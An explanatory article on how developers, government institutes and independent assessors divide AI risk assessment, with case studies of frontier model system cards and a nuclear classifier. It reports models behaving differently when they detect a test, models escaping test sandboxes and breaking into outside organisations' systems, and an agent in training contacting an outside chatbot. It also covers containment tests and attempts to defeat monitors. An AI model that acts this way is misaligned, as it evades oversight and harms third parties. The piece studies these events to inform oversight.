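# How companies, governments and independent assessors can share the work of AI risk assessment

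## The parties and the steps of an AI risk assessment

AI risk assessment means identifying a harm that an AI model could cause, gathering evidence about it, judging how likely and how severe it is, and deciding what to do. It matters most for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, especially when a company is about to release one that can do more than its predecessors. The participants are the company that built the model, public bodies that test AI models, and organisations that belong to neither the company nor a government. People working on AI policy disagree about how these parties should divide the work, because each has something the others lack.

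On 9 November 2026 the US company Anthropic released a new model in two forms, Fable and Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards, meaning measures that stop a model from giving harmful help or acting harmfully. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos, which has looser ones. Before the release, somebody had to find out whether the model could help a person build a biological weapon or break into computer systems, whether it could speed up AI research, and whether it might cause harm without being asked to.

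Anthropic did most of that testing. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, also contributed findings. Their results appear in the system card, the document in which a developer describes the testing of a new model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the card section by section. Anthropic knew the model best but also had the most to gain from releasing it, which is the plainest reason to involve outside assessors.

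### From a possible harm to a decision

An AI risk assessment has six steps: describe a harm and how it could happen, build an evaluation, run it, interpret the result, decide, and monitor the model in use. The biological tests on Mythos 5.2 are a good example of each step.

An assessor writes a threat model to make a worry such as "the model might help terrorists" specific enough to test. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a threat model as a structured way of mapping how a risk may materialise: who would do what, how the model would help them, and where they would otherwise get stuck. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, distinguishes two routes. On one, the model gives meaningful help to a person with a basic technical background who wants to make a known weapon. On the other, somebody who wants to develop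 a new weapon is held back by a shortage of rare experts, whom the model might replace. Each route has a threshold, a level of capability or risk that the developer sets in advance and that obliges it to take a stated action. Anthropic calls the lower threshold CB-1 and the higher one CB-2. This step therefore produces a written threat model and, usually, a threshold to test against.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. To build one, evaluators turn the threat model into a task, a way of scoring it, and something to compare the score with. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave teams who could use the model one of two hard research problems, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths, with 16 participants on each. A test like this is meant to measure uplift, the difference that the model makes to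 what people can achieve. The best way to measure uplift is still unsettled, and NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to uplift evaluations. An earlier NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers a simpler kind of test, the benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions that software can score.

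Running the evaluation produces raw results, such as scores and transcripts. Their meaning depends on which version of the model was tested, since developers keep changing a model until its release and often afterwards. It also depends on whether the safeguards were on. If a model refuses every question about viruses, testers learn something about its refusals but very little about its knowledge. Developers therefore frequently give government testers versions with reduced safeguards or none, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports.

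In the Mythos 5.2 system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, an earlier Anthropic model. Thirteen of the 16 participants on the bacteriophage problem thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

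Anthropic concluded that this evidence did not show the model could replace a rare expert. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what higher number would have crossed the threshold. He wrote that decisions about such thresholds are ultimately "a function of vibes". His complaint seems fair. The 15 days and the participants' opinions are both guesses about what would have happened without the model, and a precise-looking figure can hide that.

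Interpreting test results is a separate skill from testing, and a different organisation can do it. Building and running a test is fact generation, which produces new evidence. Interpretation is evidence analysis, which means judging what the evidence shows about the risk. Interpretation has become harder because models increasingly notice when they are in a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that, in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2's behaviour, readings of the model's internal states linked its belief that it was in a test to a concrete choice it made. According to cheema, Anthropic offers little estimate of how that belief changed the model's behaviour. A good score may therefore be weaker evidence than it appears of what the model does when it takes the situation to be real.

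Interpretation produces a judgement and the reasons for it. Sometimes these are set out in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, or in a risk report, a developer's written account of its models' risks and the evidence for its conclusions. In its chapter on misaligned models (models that pursue aims their makers did not intend), Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) starts with a threat model, argues for eight claims in turn, and lists the ways they could be wrong before giving an overall rating.

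The next step is to decide what to do with the model. The developer can release it to everyone, release it with extra safeguards, restrict it to vetted users, hold it back, or stop developing it. Published frameworks tie some of these actions to thresholds in advance. According to Bengio and colleagues, Meta's framework rules out release at a "high" level of risk and calls for an end to development at a "critical" level. Anthropic chose the split between Fable and Mythos for its November model. The same evidence can support different decisions. Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's view that the model had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, citing METR's estimate, published days earlier, that AI was already speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9.

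The last step is monitoring the model in use, which often starts before public release because companies use new models internally first. Monitoring produces records of how people use the model and of incidents, which *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines as real-world events that have led to harm, loss or policy violations. These records can change an earlier judgement. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, for example, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. When such evidence appears, the assessors return to the threat model and repeat the steps.

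### The three parties

A developer is a company that trains a large AI model and decides how to release it and who may use it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. A government evaluator is a public body that tests AI models. UK AISI is one, and its US counterpart is a centre inside NIST, part of the Department of Commerce. Singapore and Kenya also have institutes. A third-party assessor is an organisation outside both the developer and the government that tests models or reviews the developer's claims about them. Examples are METR and Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their users or developers.

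An older set of terms, common in auditing, classifies assessments by how independent the assessor is of the developer. In a first-party assessment, the developer examines its own model, and in a second-party assessment, it hires a contractor to do so. A third-party assessor has no such tie to the developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) uses these terms strictly, requiring that a third party have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer.

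By that standard, few outside assessments of unreleased models qualify. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic had the opportunity to review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. This arrangement gave METR more independence than a hired contractor but less than an assessor with no agreement with the developer. The term "third-party assessor" is commonly used for this whole range, including firms that the developer pays, so readers have to check each time who paid and who could change the text.

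### What each of them has and lacks

A developer knows its model better than anyone else does. It holds the training records, internal test results and usage logs, and employs the staff who can explain them. It also has models that outsiders have never seen, and it can fix faults directly. But it has a conflict of interest. Many of the possible harms fall on people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders, and Bengio and colleagues point out that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose business to a less cautious rival. Even an honest developer has blind spots. Bommasani and colleagues note that its staff may have little in common with the people its products affect most.

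Developers run most of the process. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) observes that they largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. Most rules allow this. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examines 136 provisions in countries and regions outside the leading AI powers and finds that 90 provide for self-assessment. Thirty allow an independent third party, and some of those leave open who does the assessment.

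Governments can pass laws, demand documents and forbid sales, and they know things about weapons programmes and foreign hackers that no company should know. The US centre's agreements with developers allow tests in classified settings, and experts from across the government can take part.

The body that runs the tests seldom holds the state's powers itself. In *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the NIST centre describes its agreements with developers as voluntary. Its remit also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology by foreign governments, which fits poorly with neutral testing. UK AISI's access also depends on the developer's consent, which can change from one model version to the next. In September 2026, Anthropic left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations for the first time, Kelly (2026)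 reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. UK AISI had been able to test the preceding model, Mythos 5, even while access was limited to selected US organisations, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Its tests were back in the system card by Mythos 5.2.

Staff are also in short supply. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the US centre is tiny and had no permanent leader in November 2026. Government evaluators differ a great deal. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied three joint tests by an international network of institutes. In one of them, which Singapore and the UK led, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. There is no record of Kenya running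 a model. Kenya had knowledge that the leaders needed, but the record does not establish that it could have repeated the test alone.

The third-party assessor contributes independence, which Adan and colleagues define as evaluators' ability to choose their methods, interpret their results and publish them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and funds. They add that an evaluator must also be able to run and repeat its tests, and to sustain its work over the years. Outsiders can also bring more people to the work. Bommasani and colleagues estimate that thousands are willing to look for risks in AI models, far more than any company has on its own team.

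All of this depends on access, which the developer grants. For its work on Mythos 5.2, METR had some information from Anthropic and API access, which let it send the model requests and read the replies. OpenAI's safety framework provides for outside evaluation of a model's most dangerous capabilities "when available and feasible", if OpenAI thinks that a release warrants deeper testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes this passage and marks it down. Access for one test also does not guarantee access for the next. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that companies frequently update their systems without letting outsiders reassess the risk. Testing even public models can be risky for researchers, because some companies' terms of service prohibit safety research. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal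 protection for independent evaluators.

### From the 2023 commitments to the arrangements of 2026

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to have both their own staff and outsiders test their systems before release, and to share information with governments and civil society. The testing was to include red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) records that it was to cover misuse, risks to society, and national security concerns such as biology and cyberattacks.

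The first government evaluators followed within months. In November 2023 the UK held the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and launched its AI Safety Institute. The US announced an institute of the same name at the summit, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. Further summits took place in Seoul in May 2024, where developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and in Paris in February 2025. That month the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in autumn 2026, around the time of the presidential order reported in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026).

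In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, the EU issued its code of practice for general-purpose AI, and California passed a transparency law, SB 53. In May 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In September, the White House and the leading companies reached a voluntary accord, and Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their laboratories. California also created an official status for organisations that verify AI systems, though no developer has to hire one. Of the state laws that Kalkar and colleagues list as enacted, only the one Illinois adopted in July 2026 requires large developers to undergo outside audits, which will take place annually from 2028.

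## Choosing which party does which step

A law can require a developer to hire an outside auditor, as an Illinois law will from 2028, without specifying which parts of the work the auditor should do. The party best able to build a test may be a poor choice to judge the result. Researchers have proposed several ways to divide the work, based mostly on reasoning and on experience from other industries, because AI risk assessment is too new to have much of a record.

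### How nine other fields divide an audit

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes (eight in the United States and one in the European Union) in fields such as medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear power plants. They split each audit into three stages (developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it) and recorded who did each: a public body, an auditor appointed by a public body, an auditor chosen by the company, or the company itself.

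Public bodies turned out to do more of the work where an audit is "critical". Four things make an audit critical: uncertainty about the risk, the harm outsiders could suffer, the cost of checking the company's claims, and the damage the audit's information could do if misused. In nuclear cybersecurity, where the potential harm is high and the information is sensitive, public bodies judge the evidence and share the job of collecting it with the companies' own staff. For radio devices, which are much less dangerous and very numerous, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only checks the auditors.

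Choosing between a public body and a private auditor involves a trade-off between public accountability and efficiency. A public body does not depend on the company for its income, but it hires slowly and cannot easily expand when its workload grows. Private auditors are more flexible and often more specialised, but they have a reason to be lenient if they want the company to choose them again.

Stein and colleagues derived three steps for policymakers from these findings. The first is to judge how critical the audit is. If it is very critical, independence matters most, and a public body or its appointee should do it. If it is less critical, efficiency matters more, so the second step is to find out who already has the staff, skills and access, or could acquire them cheaply, and how many audits there will be. The third is to choose the type of auditor that fits. By this reasoning, a company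 should choose its own auditor only when the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised, which is true of few AI evaluations.

One recommendation is that public bodies take a direct part in testing AI for critical risks, especially when the tests involve the model's internals or sensitive information. Private firms under public oversight could audit a company's governance and most of its security, and run standard benchmarks.

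The evidence for this method is weaker than its tidy steps suggest. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they studied how industries divide audits and did not measure which divisions work. An industry's present arrangement may be the result of an old political compromise. Their scoring also does not settle where AI belongs. On a scale from 1 to 3, averaged over all the factors they considered, accounting scored 1.43, nuclear cybersecurity scored 2.66, and advanced AI received a range from 1.7 to 2.86. A government could therefore use the same method to justify treating AI a little more strictly than company accounts or more strictly than a reactor's computers. The case for direct public testing depends on first judging that the risks are severe.

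Acting on that judgement would take a lot of people. Stein and colleagues estimated that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the US or the EU might need hundreds of staff for AI audits. They scaled the staff of regulators in other industries to the size of the US generative AI industry in 2024, which was then worth $25 billion. Staffing at aviation's rate would mean 600 to 900 people, and at accounting's rate fewer than 30. They call these figures rough, and the industry has grown since. The US centre has far fewer staff than the higher estimates.

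### Who should build the evaluation

Stein and colleagues expected every type of auditor to have some part in developing methods, but said little more about it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines this stage in detail. Merlin Stein is one of its fifteen authors, so the two works are not independent. The choice of who builds a test matters because the builder decides what it covers and how much effort goes into drawing out the model's abilities. A developer could build a test of dangerous skills that its model is sure to fail, and then report that the model lacks them.

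Thurnherr and colleagues describe four approaches:

| Who builds the evaluation | Advantages | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| A government evaluator | Independence, information security, access to classified data | Uses a lot of public resources and does little to help other evaluators develop |
| A government evaluator with contracted experts | Specialist skills, easy oversight, access to classified data | Uses a lot of resources, and coordination takes effort |
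| Third parties with grants from governments or developers | More evaluators, more replication, room for experiments | Less quality control and public accountability |
| The developer | Expert staff, low cost | Conflict of interest, less outside oversight |

A decision-maker chooses which party does each step by looking at the risk and the testing method. Thurnherr and colleagues mention nine criteria in their abstract but list eight in the text, four about the risk and four about the method.

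The first criterion about the risk is expertise. A good test of biological risk, for example, needs people who know virology. The second is the sensitivity of the information, since some tests need classified data and builders with security clearances. Thurnherr and colleagues warn against exaggerating this need. Much of the work on biological risk needs no secrets. For instance, a test can measure how well a model helps somebody fix a failed laboratory procedure. The third criterion is urgency. If serious harm could come soon and no adequate test exists, whoever can build one fastest should do it. The fourth is the builder's incentive to prevent the harm. Where companies and third parties both have competing interests, government should do more.

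The first criterion for choosing who builds a test method is how much access to the model they need. Some tests work on any model, so somebody with no special access can write them, but others require repeated work on one particular model. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the builder should be able to modify the model as freely as a criminal could. The builder also needs enough money for experts, computing and other expenses, and skill in getting the most out of AI models. The last criterion is verifiability, or how easily a public body could confirm that the finished test works. Good documentation, established standards and replication by other researchers all help.

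The decision-maker first rules out every party that could not build the evaluation, for example because it lacks the skills, clearances or access. The decision-maker then looks for the most suitable of the remaining parties, considering who would be quickest and most efficient and who is independent enough given the importance of the risk. A party whose interests conflict with the public's may still be acceptable, provided a public body would notice if the test did not work. How long it would take to notice also matters.

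Thurnherr and colleagues apply this to three cases. They would have government build a test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, using deep access to the model. For an uplift study on biological weapons that uses only unclassified information, they favor funding several third parties and perhaps also requiring developers to build tests that others can verify. They suggest the same for tests of cyber misuse that need only ordinary access. The first case differs from the others because it involves classified data and deep access, not because it is more severe, since they rate the potential harm as high in all three.

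There is a practical need for more organizations to build evaluations. In 2026 the outside group MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's conclusion about chemical and biological risk from Mythos 5.1. It urged Anthropic to work with third parties on new evaluations for CB-2, the threshold that concerns whether a model can replace rare experts. The newest automated CB-2 evaluation that MCNAIR knew of was an RNA sequence design task that had appeared in May with an earlier model.

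### Why fact-finders and judges might be different people

The organisation that builds and runs a test often also judges what the result means for the overall risk. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, distinguishes these steps as fact generation and evidence analysis. He doubts that they naturally belong together and finds it odd that so many papers on AI auditing combine them.

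One of his reasons is that testing and assessing overall risk take different skills. Someone who is good at breaking into a company's network may be no good at judging an argument about catastrophic risk. He also suspects that, when the risks are greatest, third parties will produce only a small part of the relevant facts and developers will report the rest. If so, whoever assesses the overall risk will work mostly from other people's findings and gain little from employing the testers. Another advantage is that a separate analyst has no test of its own to defend.

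Thurnherr and colleagues point out that interpreting a result accurately can take detailed knowledge of how the evaluation was built, which is a reason to be careful about having different parties run and interpret tests. A low score on a hacking test may mean that the model cannot hack, or that the testers spent only an afternoon trying. This seems to be mainly a reason for testers to hand over good records. When they cannot share those records, as with classified tests, it is a reason for the same party to do both jobs.

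One organisation can do both kinds of work, as METR does. Shlegeris classes METR's tests of dangerous capabilities as fact generation and its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk as evidence analysis. He puts METR's *Frontier Risk Report* under both.

He describes several other differences between assessments, some of which affect who should do the work. One is whether the conclusion depends on facts that the assessor has seen but the reader hasn't. He calls this "evidence-laundering", though he does not mean it as an insult and plans to find a better name. The hidden facts may be the developer's trade secrets or the assessor's own, such as a set of dangerous test questions. Another difference is whether the assessor tries to make developers easy to compare. Comparisons put pressure on the worst performers, but they also give developers more to lose by sharing their secrets. So rankings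 probably suit organisations that work from public evidence better than those that need a developer's cooperation.

Organisations that rely on public evidence have to decide how to rate a developer that discloses little. Assuming the worst gives developers a reason to be open, while making a best guess lets a developer with something to hide do better by keeping quiet. AI Lab Watch, a website that graded developers, at first rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little about it. According to Shlegeris, some people at Google DeepMind said that this made the site less credible to them. He also separates assessments of current risk from assessments of whether a developer is preparing for later risks. Assessments of preparation depend much more on contested predictions, so choosing an assessor partly means choosing whose predictions to trust.

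### Harms that depend on how people use a model

Most of these proposals focus on testing the model, but in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) distinguish three layers of evaluation: what the model can do, how people interact with it, and its effects on society. In their example of misinformation, a capability test measures how often a model gets facts wrong. Whether those errors mislead anybody depends on who uses the application and how clearly it labels AI-generated content, and any damage to public trust depends on things like the strength of a country's fact-checking institutions.

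Weidinger and colleagues propose assigning responsibility by layer as well. This makes sense because different parties can observe different things. A developer can measure a model's errors before release, and the company that runs an application can study its users. Effects on society show up in elections, schools and hospitals, which public bodies and outside researchers can observe better than any AI company can.

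The boundaries between layers are blurred in practice. OpenAI both trains the models behind ChatGPT and runs the application, so it has duties at two layers. Weidinger and colleagues add that developers can often control how the layers interact, even when the effects are complex. Dividing the work by layer would therefore fail if a developer used it to disclaim responsibility for every harm that arises in use.

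An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that policymakers should rely less on developers, and on the companies that deploy their models, to manage risk by themselves. Drawing on older research into regulation, it argues that even firms acting in good faith lack independence, represent few people beyond those with an economic stake in them, and have routines that can filter out the information about risk that a regulator wants them to find. The essay also gives the opposing view, that companies have so much more expertise and money than governments that no other arrangement is realistic. It responds that the companies' expertise is necessary but not sufficient.

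One of the essay's examples is chatbots. Developers train models to refuse certain kinds of content, but users' very long conversations can weaken the effect of that training. The essay compares this with the car industry, where manufacturers have to allow for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles even when the contract forbids it. A company that tests only the uses it intended will miss such failures. The essay therefore calls for people with relevant expertise to help decide which harms matter and where to intervene, which would involve them while the threat model is still being written.

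It also recommends that risk management start from harms in the world and work backwards to their causes. This is good advice for chatbots, where there are users and injuries to study, but it is less helpful for biological weapons, where the point is to act before any harm occurs.

### Three illustrations

The next three cases are hypothetical and show how the criteria work and where they conflict. They also apply the criteria to running and judging evaluations, which goes beyond what Thurnherr and colleagues intended.

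Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model could help a trained biologist make a weapon, and the best test compares the model's answers with classified records of past weapons programmes. Most of the developer's staff and most third parties lack the clearances to run that test. AISI, the British institute, similarly justifies having state evaluators on the grounds that they can use information others cannot when they assess national security risks. But the government may have few experts, and the developer may plan to release the model in three weeks. A third party that already has an unclassified test would be much quicker.

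Secrecy law applies even when an assessment is urgent, but the government can reduce the amount of work that involves classified information. A third party could run the unclassified test immediately, while cleared officials carry out the comparison. Those officials would have to judge the classified part, since hardly anyone else is allowed to see the evidence. The developer would have to trust their conclusion without seeing most of the facts behind it.

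Testing whether a chatbot gives everyday harmful advice, such as telling people to stop taking their prescribed medicine, requires no secret information. Anyone can use the chatbot, and whoever builds the test mainly needs doctors. Almost any party could do this, so the choice depends on which one is most suitable. The developer has the best material because it has records of real conversations, which a good test should resemble. But it also has a reason to prefer a lenient test, since users may like an agreeable chatbot more than a careful one.

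Outsiders can check the developer's score by running the same questions on the public product, which resolves much of this conflict. So the developer could reasonably run the test on every new version, as long as a third party working with doctors writes the questions and sets the pass mark. The third party should keep some questions secret so that the developer can't train the model on them. Public health researchers should study whether the advice is making people ill across a whole country.

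Internal deployment is the hardest case. A developer might already use an unreleased model to write much of the company's code, and someone needs to assess whether the model could sabotage this work or evade the company's monitoring. Only the developer has the evidence, which consists of logs, incident reports, the model's permissions and tests of the monitoring system. The developer is therefore the only party able to do the assessment, even though it is the least independent, and outsiders cannot check its results by rerunning the tests.

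A weakness of this method is that access counts towards capability, and the developer decides who gets access. A developer could make itself the only capable party by refusing everyone else, and independence would never be considered. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies could support third parties by negotiating access on their behalf or requiring developers to grant it, which could also solve this problem. A lack of access should therefore count differently from a lack of skill, because a company can open its records to a reviewer as soon as it decides to, while training a biosecurity expert can take years.

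If outsiders have access, the work can be split using Shlegeris's distinction between generating facts and analysing them. The developer would produce most of the facts, outsiders would check some of the important ones themselves, and a separate reviewer would judge the evidence as a whole. Parts of this already happen. Shlegeris's examples include David Rein's attempt to defeat Anthropic's monitoring systems, which generated new facts, and METR's review of the sabotage report, which analysed existing ones.

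Thurnherr and colleagues give their criteria no weights and do not claim that their framework is enough to settle every decision, but the cases suggest an order. Legal limits on information come first, because nobody can negotiate them away. The severity of the harm then determines how much independence is needed, and verifiability determines whether a party with a conflict of interest can still be trusted with the job. Urgency deserves more suspicion than it gets, because it may come from a release date set by the developer rather than from a dangerous capability. If the fastest party always got the job when time was short, a developer could win it by leaving everyone else too little time.

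### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, have worked together on a risk assessment that neither could do alone. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to see whether people could misuse it for purposes such as developing weapons. Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model had been used in a top-secret environment.

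After a year of such tests, Anthropic and the NNSA built a classifier as a safeguard. This program sorts conversations about nuclear topics into worrying and harmless ones. According to Anthropic, building it was difficult because the NNSA could not share its classified knowledge and Anthropic had to protect its users' data.

The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that separate weapons work from ordinary discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read, and they used it to build the classifier. To test the classifier without using real conversations, Anthropic generated artificial prompts from examples that the NNSA supplied. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 of these prompts. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, the NNSA checked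 the labels, and Anthropic made changes and repeated the process.

In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons-related prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes that the classifier labelled 5.2% of the harmful conversations as benign.

The absence of false alarms in the test is only weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. The three percentages imply that nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful. If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags almost 4% of harmless prompts could still flag none of those 80. In real use, harmless conversations far outnumber harmful ones, so even a 1% false-alarm rate could produce more false alarms than correct detections.

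The classifier did raise false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a portion of real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic gives no detection rate for real traffic, which would be hard to calculate because nobody knows how many harmful conversations the classifier missed.

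Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a more basic objection, which is that the project is security theatre. In her view, a model can draw only on what it was trained on, so if Claude's training material contained no nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. The accuracy figures don't settle this, because they measure how well the classifier sorts prompts, not how much help Claude could give. A model might still be dangerous if it could piece together public information. The NNSA's red-teaming may have shown whether Claude can, but Anthropic's account does not include those results.

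In this project, the developer did the building, while the government supplied the knowledge and checked the labels. This division of work doesn't exactly match any of the four approaches. Thurnherr and colleagues imagined a government evaluator in charge, with private experts under contract. Anthropic planned to share the project's approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could make similar arrangements with the NNSA.

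Such an arrangement lasts only as long as both sides are willing and able to work together. In early 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, reported that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with the company. The dispute had nothing to do with the classifier. Anthropic could keep running it without the NNSA, but it would need the agency, or someone else with the same clearances, to update the list of warning signs.

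## The developer's own assessment and the evidence it hands over

Most of the evidence in an AI risk assessment comes from the company that trained the model, no matter who judges it. Only the developer can collect some of this evidence, because nobody else can watch the model during training or search the company's records.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic responded by searching the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. Nine days later, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, it reported that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Those organisations might have noticed an intruder themselves,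 but only Anthropic could search its test transcripts for every such case.

Other parties therefore need the developer's facts and the reasoning from those facts to its conclusion. The large companies now produce both through a fairly regular procedure.

### From the framework to the written report

The procedure starts with a safety framework, the document in which a developer sets out the harms it will test for, its thresholds and the safeguards that go with them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what early frameworks shared, including conditions for halting development and an intention to test models in ways that don't underestimate their capabilities.

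OpenAI has two frameworks. Its *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own approach. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company was rewriting its safety rules in August. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* exists to meet the legal requirements of California and the EU. It covers severe harms, including any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. OpenAI sorts these risks into four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model. It has defined three tiers of capability for each category except manipulation, which it thinks it can handle better by monitoring the model after release.

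Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the company's thresholds. The one for automated AI research is met if either Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automation. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a year at double speed multiplies it by 81.

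Precise thresholds still leave a lot to judgement. Anthropic writes that it can't yet say in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed one. OpenAI sets some test scores in advance, but it treats the tests as rough proxies and bases its final decision on all the evidence. It also says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were.

The companies' results are also hard to compare. OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice weapon-maker compared with the tools available in 2021, whereas Anthropic, in its threshold for new weapons, suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind sets its own "critical capability levels" in its Frontier Safety Framework. The September 2025 version calls for a review of the safety case before an external launch once a model reaches one of these levels.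 For models that could automate AI research, it extends the review to large-scale internal use.

OpenAI's Astra model is an example of how reaching a risk threshold can change what a developer requires of itself. On 1 September 2026, *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, after an earlier assessment that it might. Under OpenAI's rules, a model at the lower level, High, can't be deployed until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks. At Critical, OpenAI also requires such safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

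The second step is testing during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), during the research stage OpenAI doesn't yet trust a model's alignment to prevent harm, so it relies on containment and monitoring. It tests the containment by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. It also evaluates how easy a model is to monitor. For example, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't.

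These controls also produce evidence. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a badly configured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models while it investigated. Eight days after the incident, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and feedback.

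Next is internal deployment, which OpenAI regards as a major change in risk, according to 日本時事新聞. Staff start using the model for real work, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before this stage, OpenAI tests the model for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. It also replays records of past work in Codex, its coding assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave. These replays are more realistic than invented tasks, and outsiders would struggle to create them without the company's records.

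Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety and alignment tests, attacks the safeguards with automated tools, and re-examines warnings its monitors raised during internal use. For the most capable models, it adds third-party testing. If it decides that the remaining risk is acceptable, it writes down its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. An outsider with that list could watch for those conditions.

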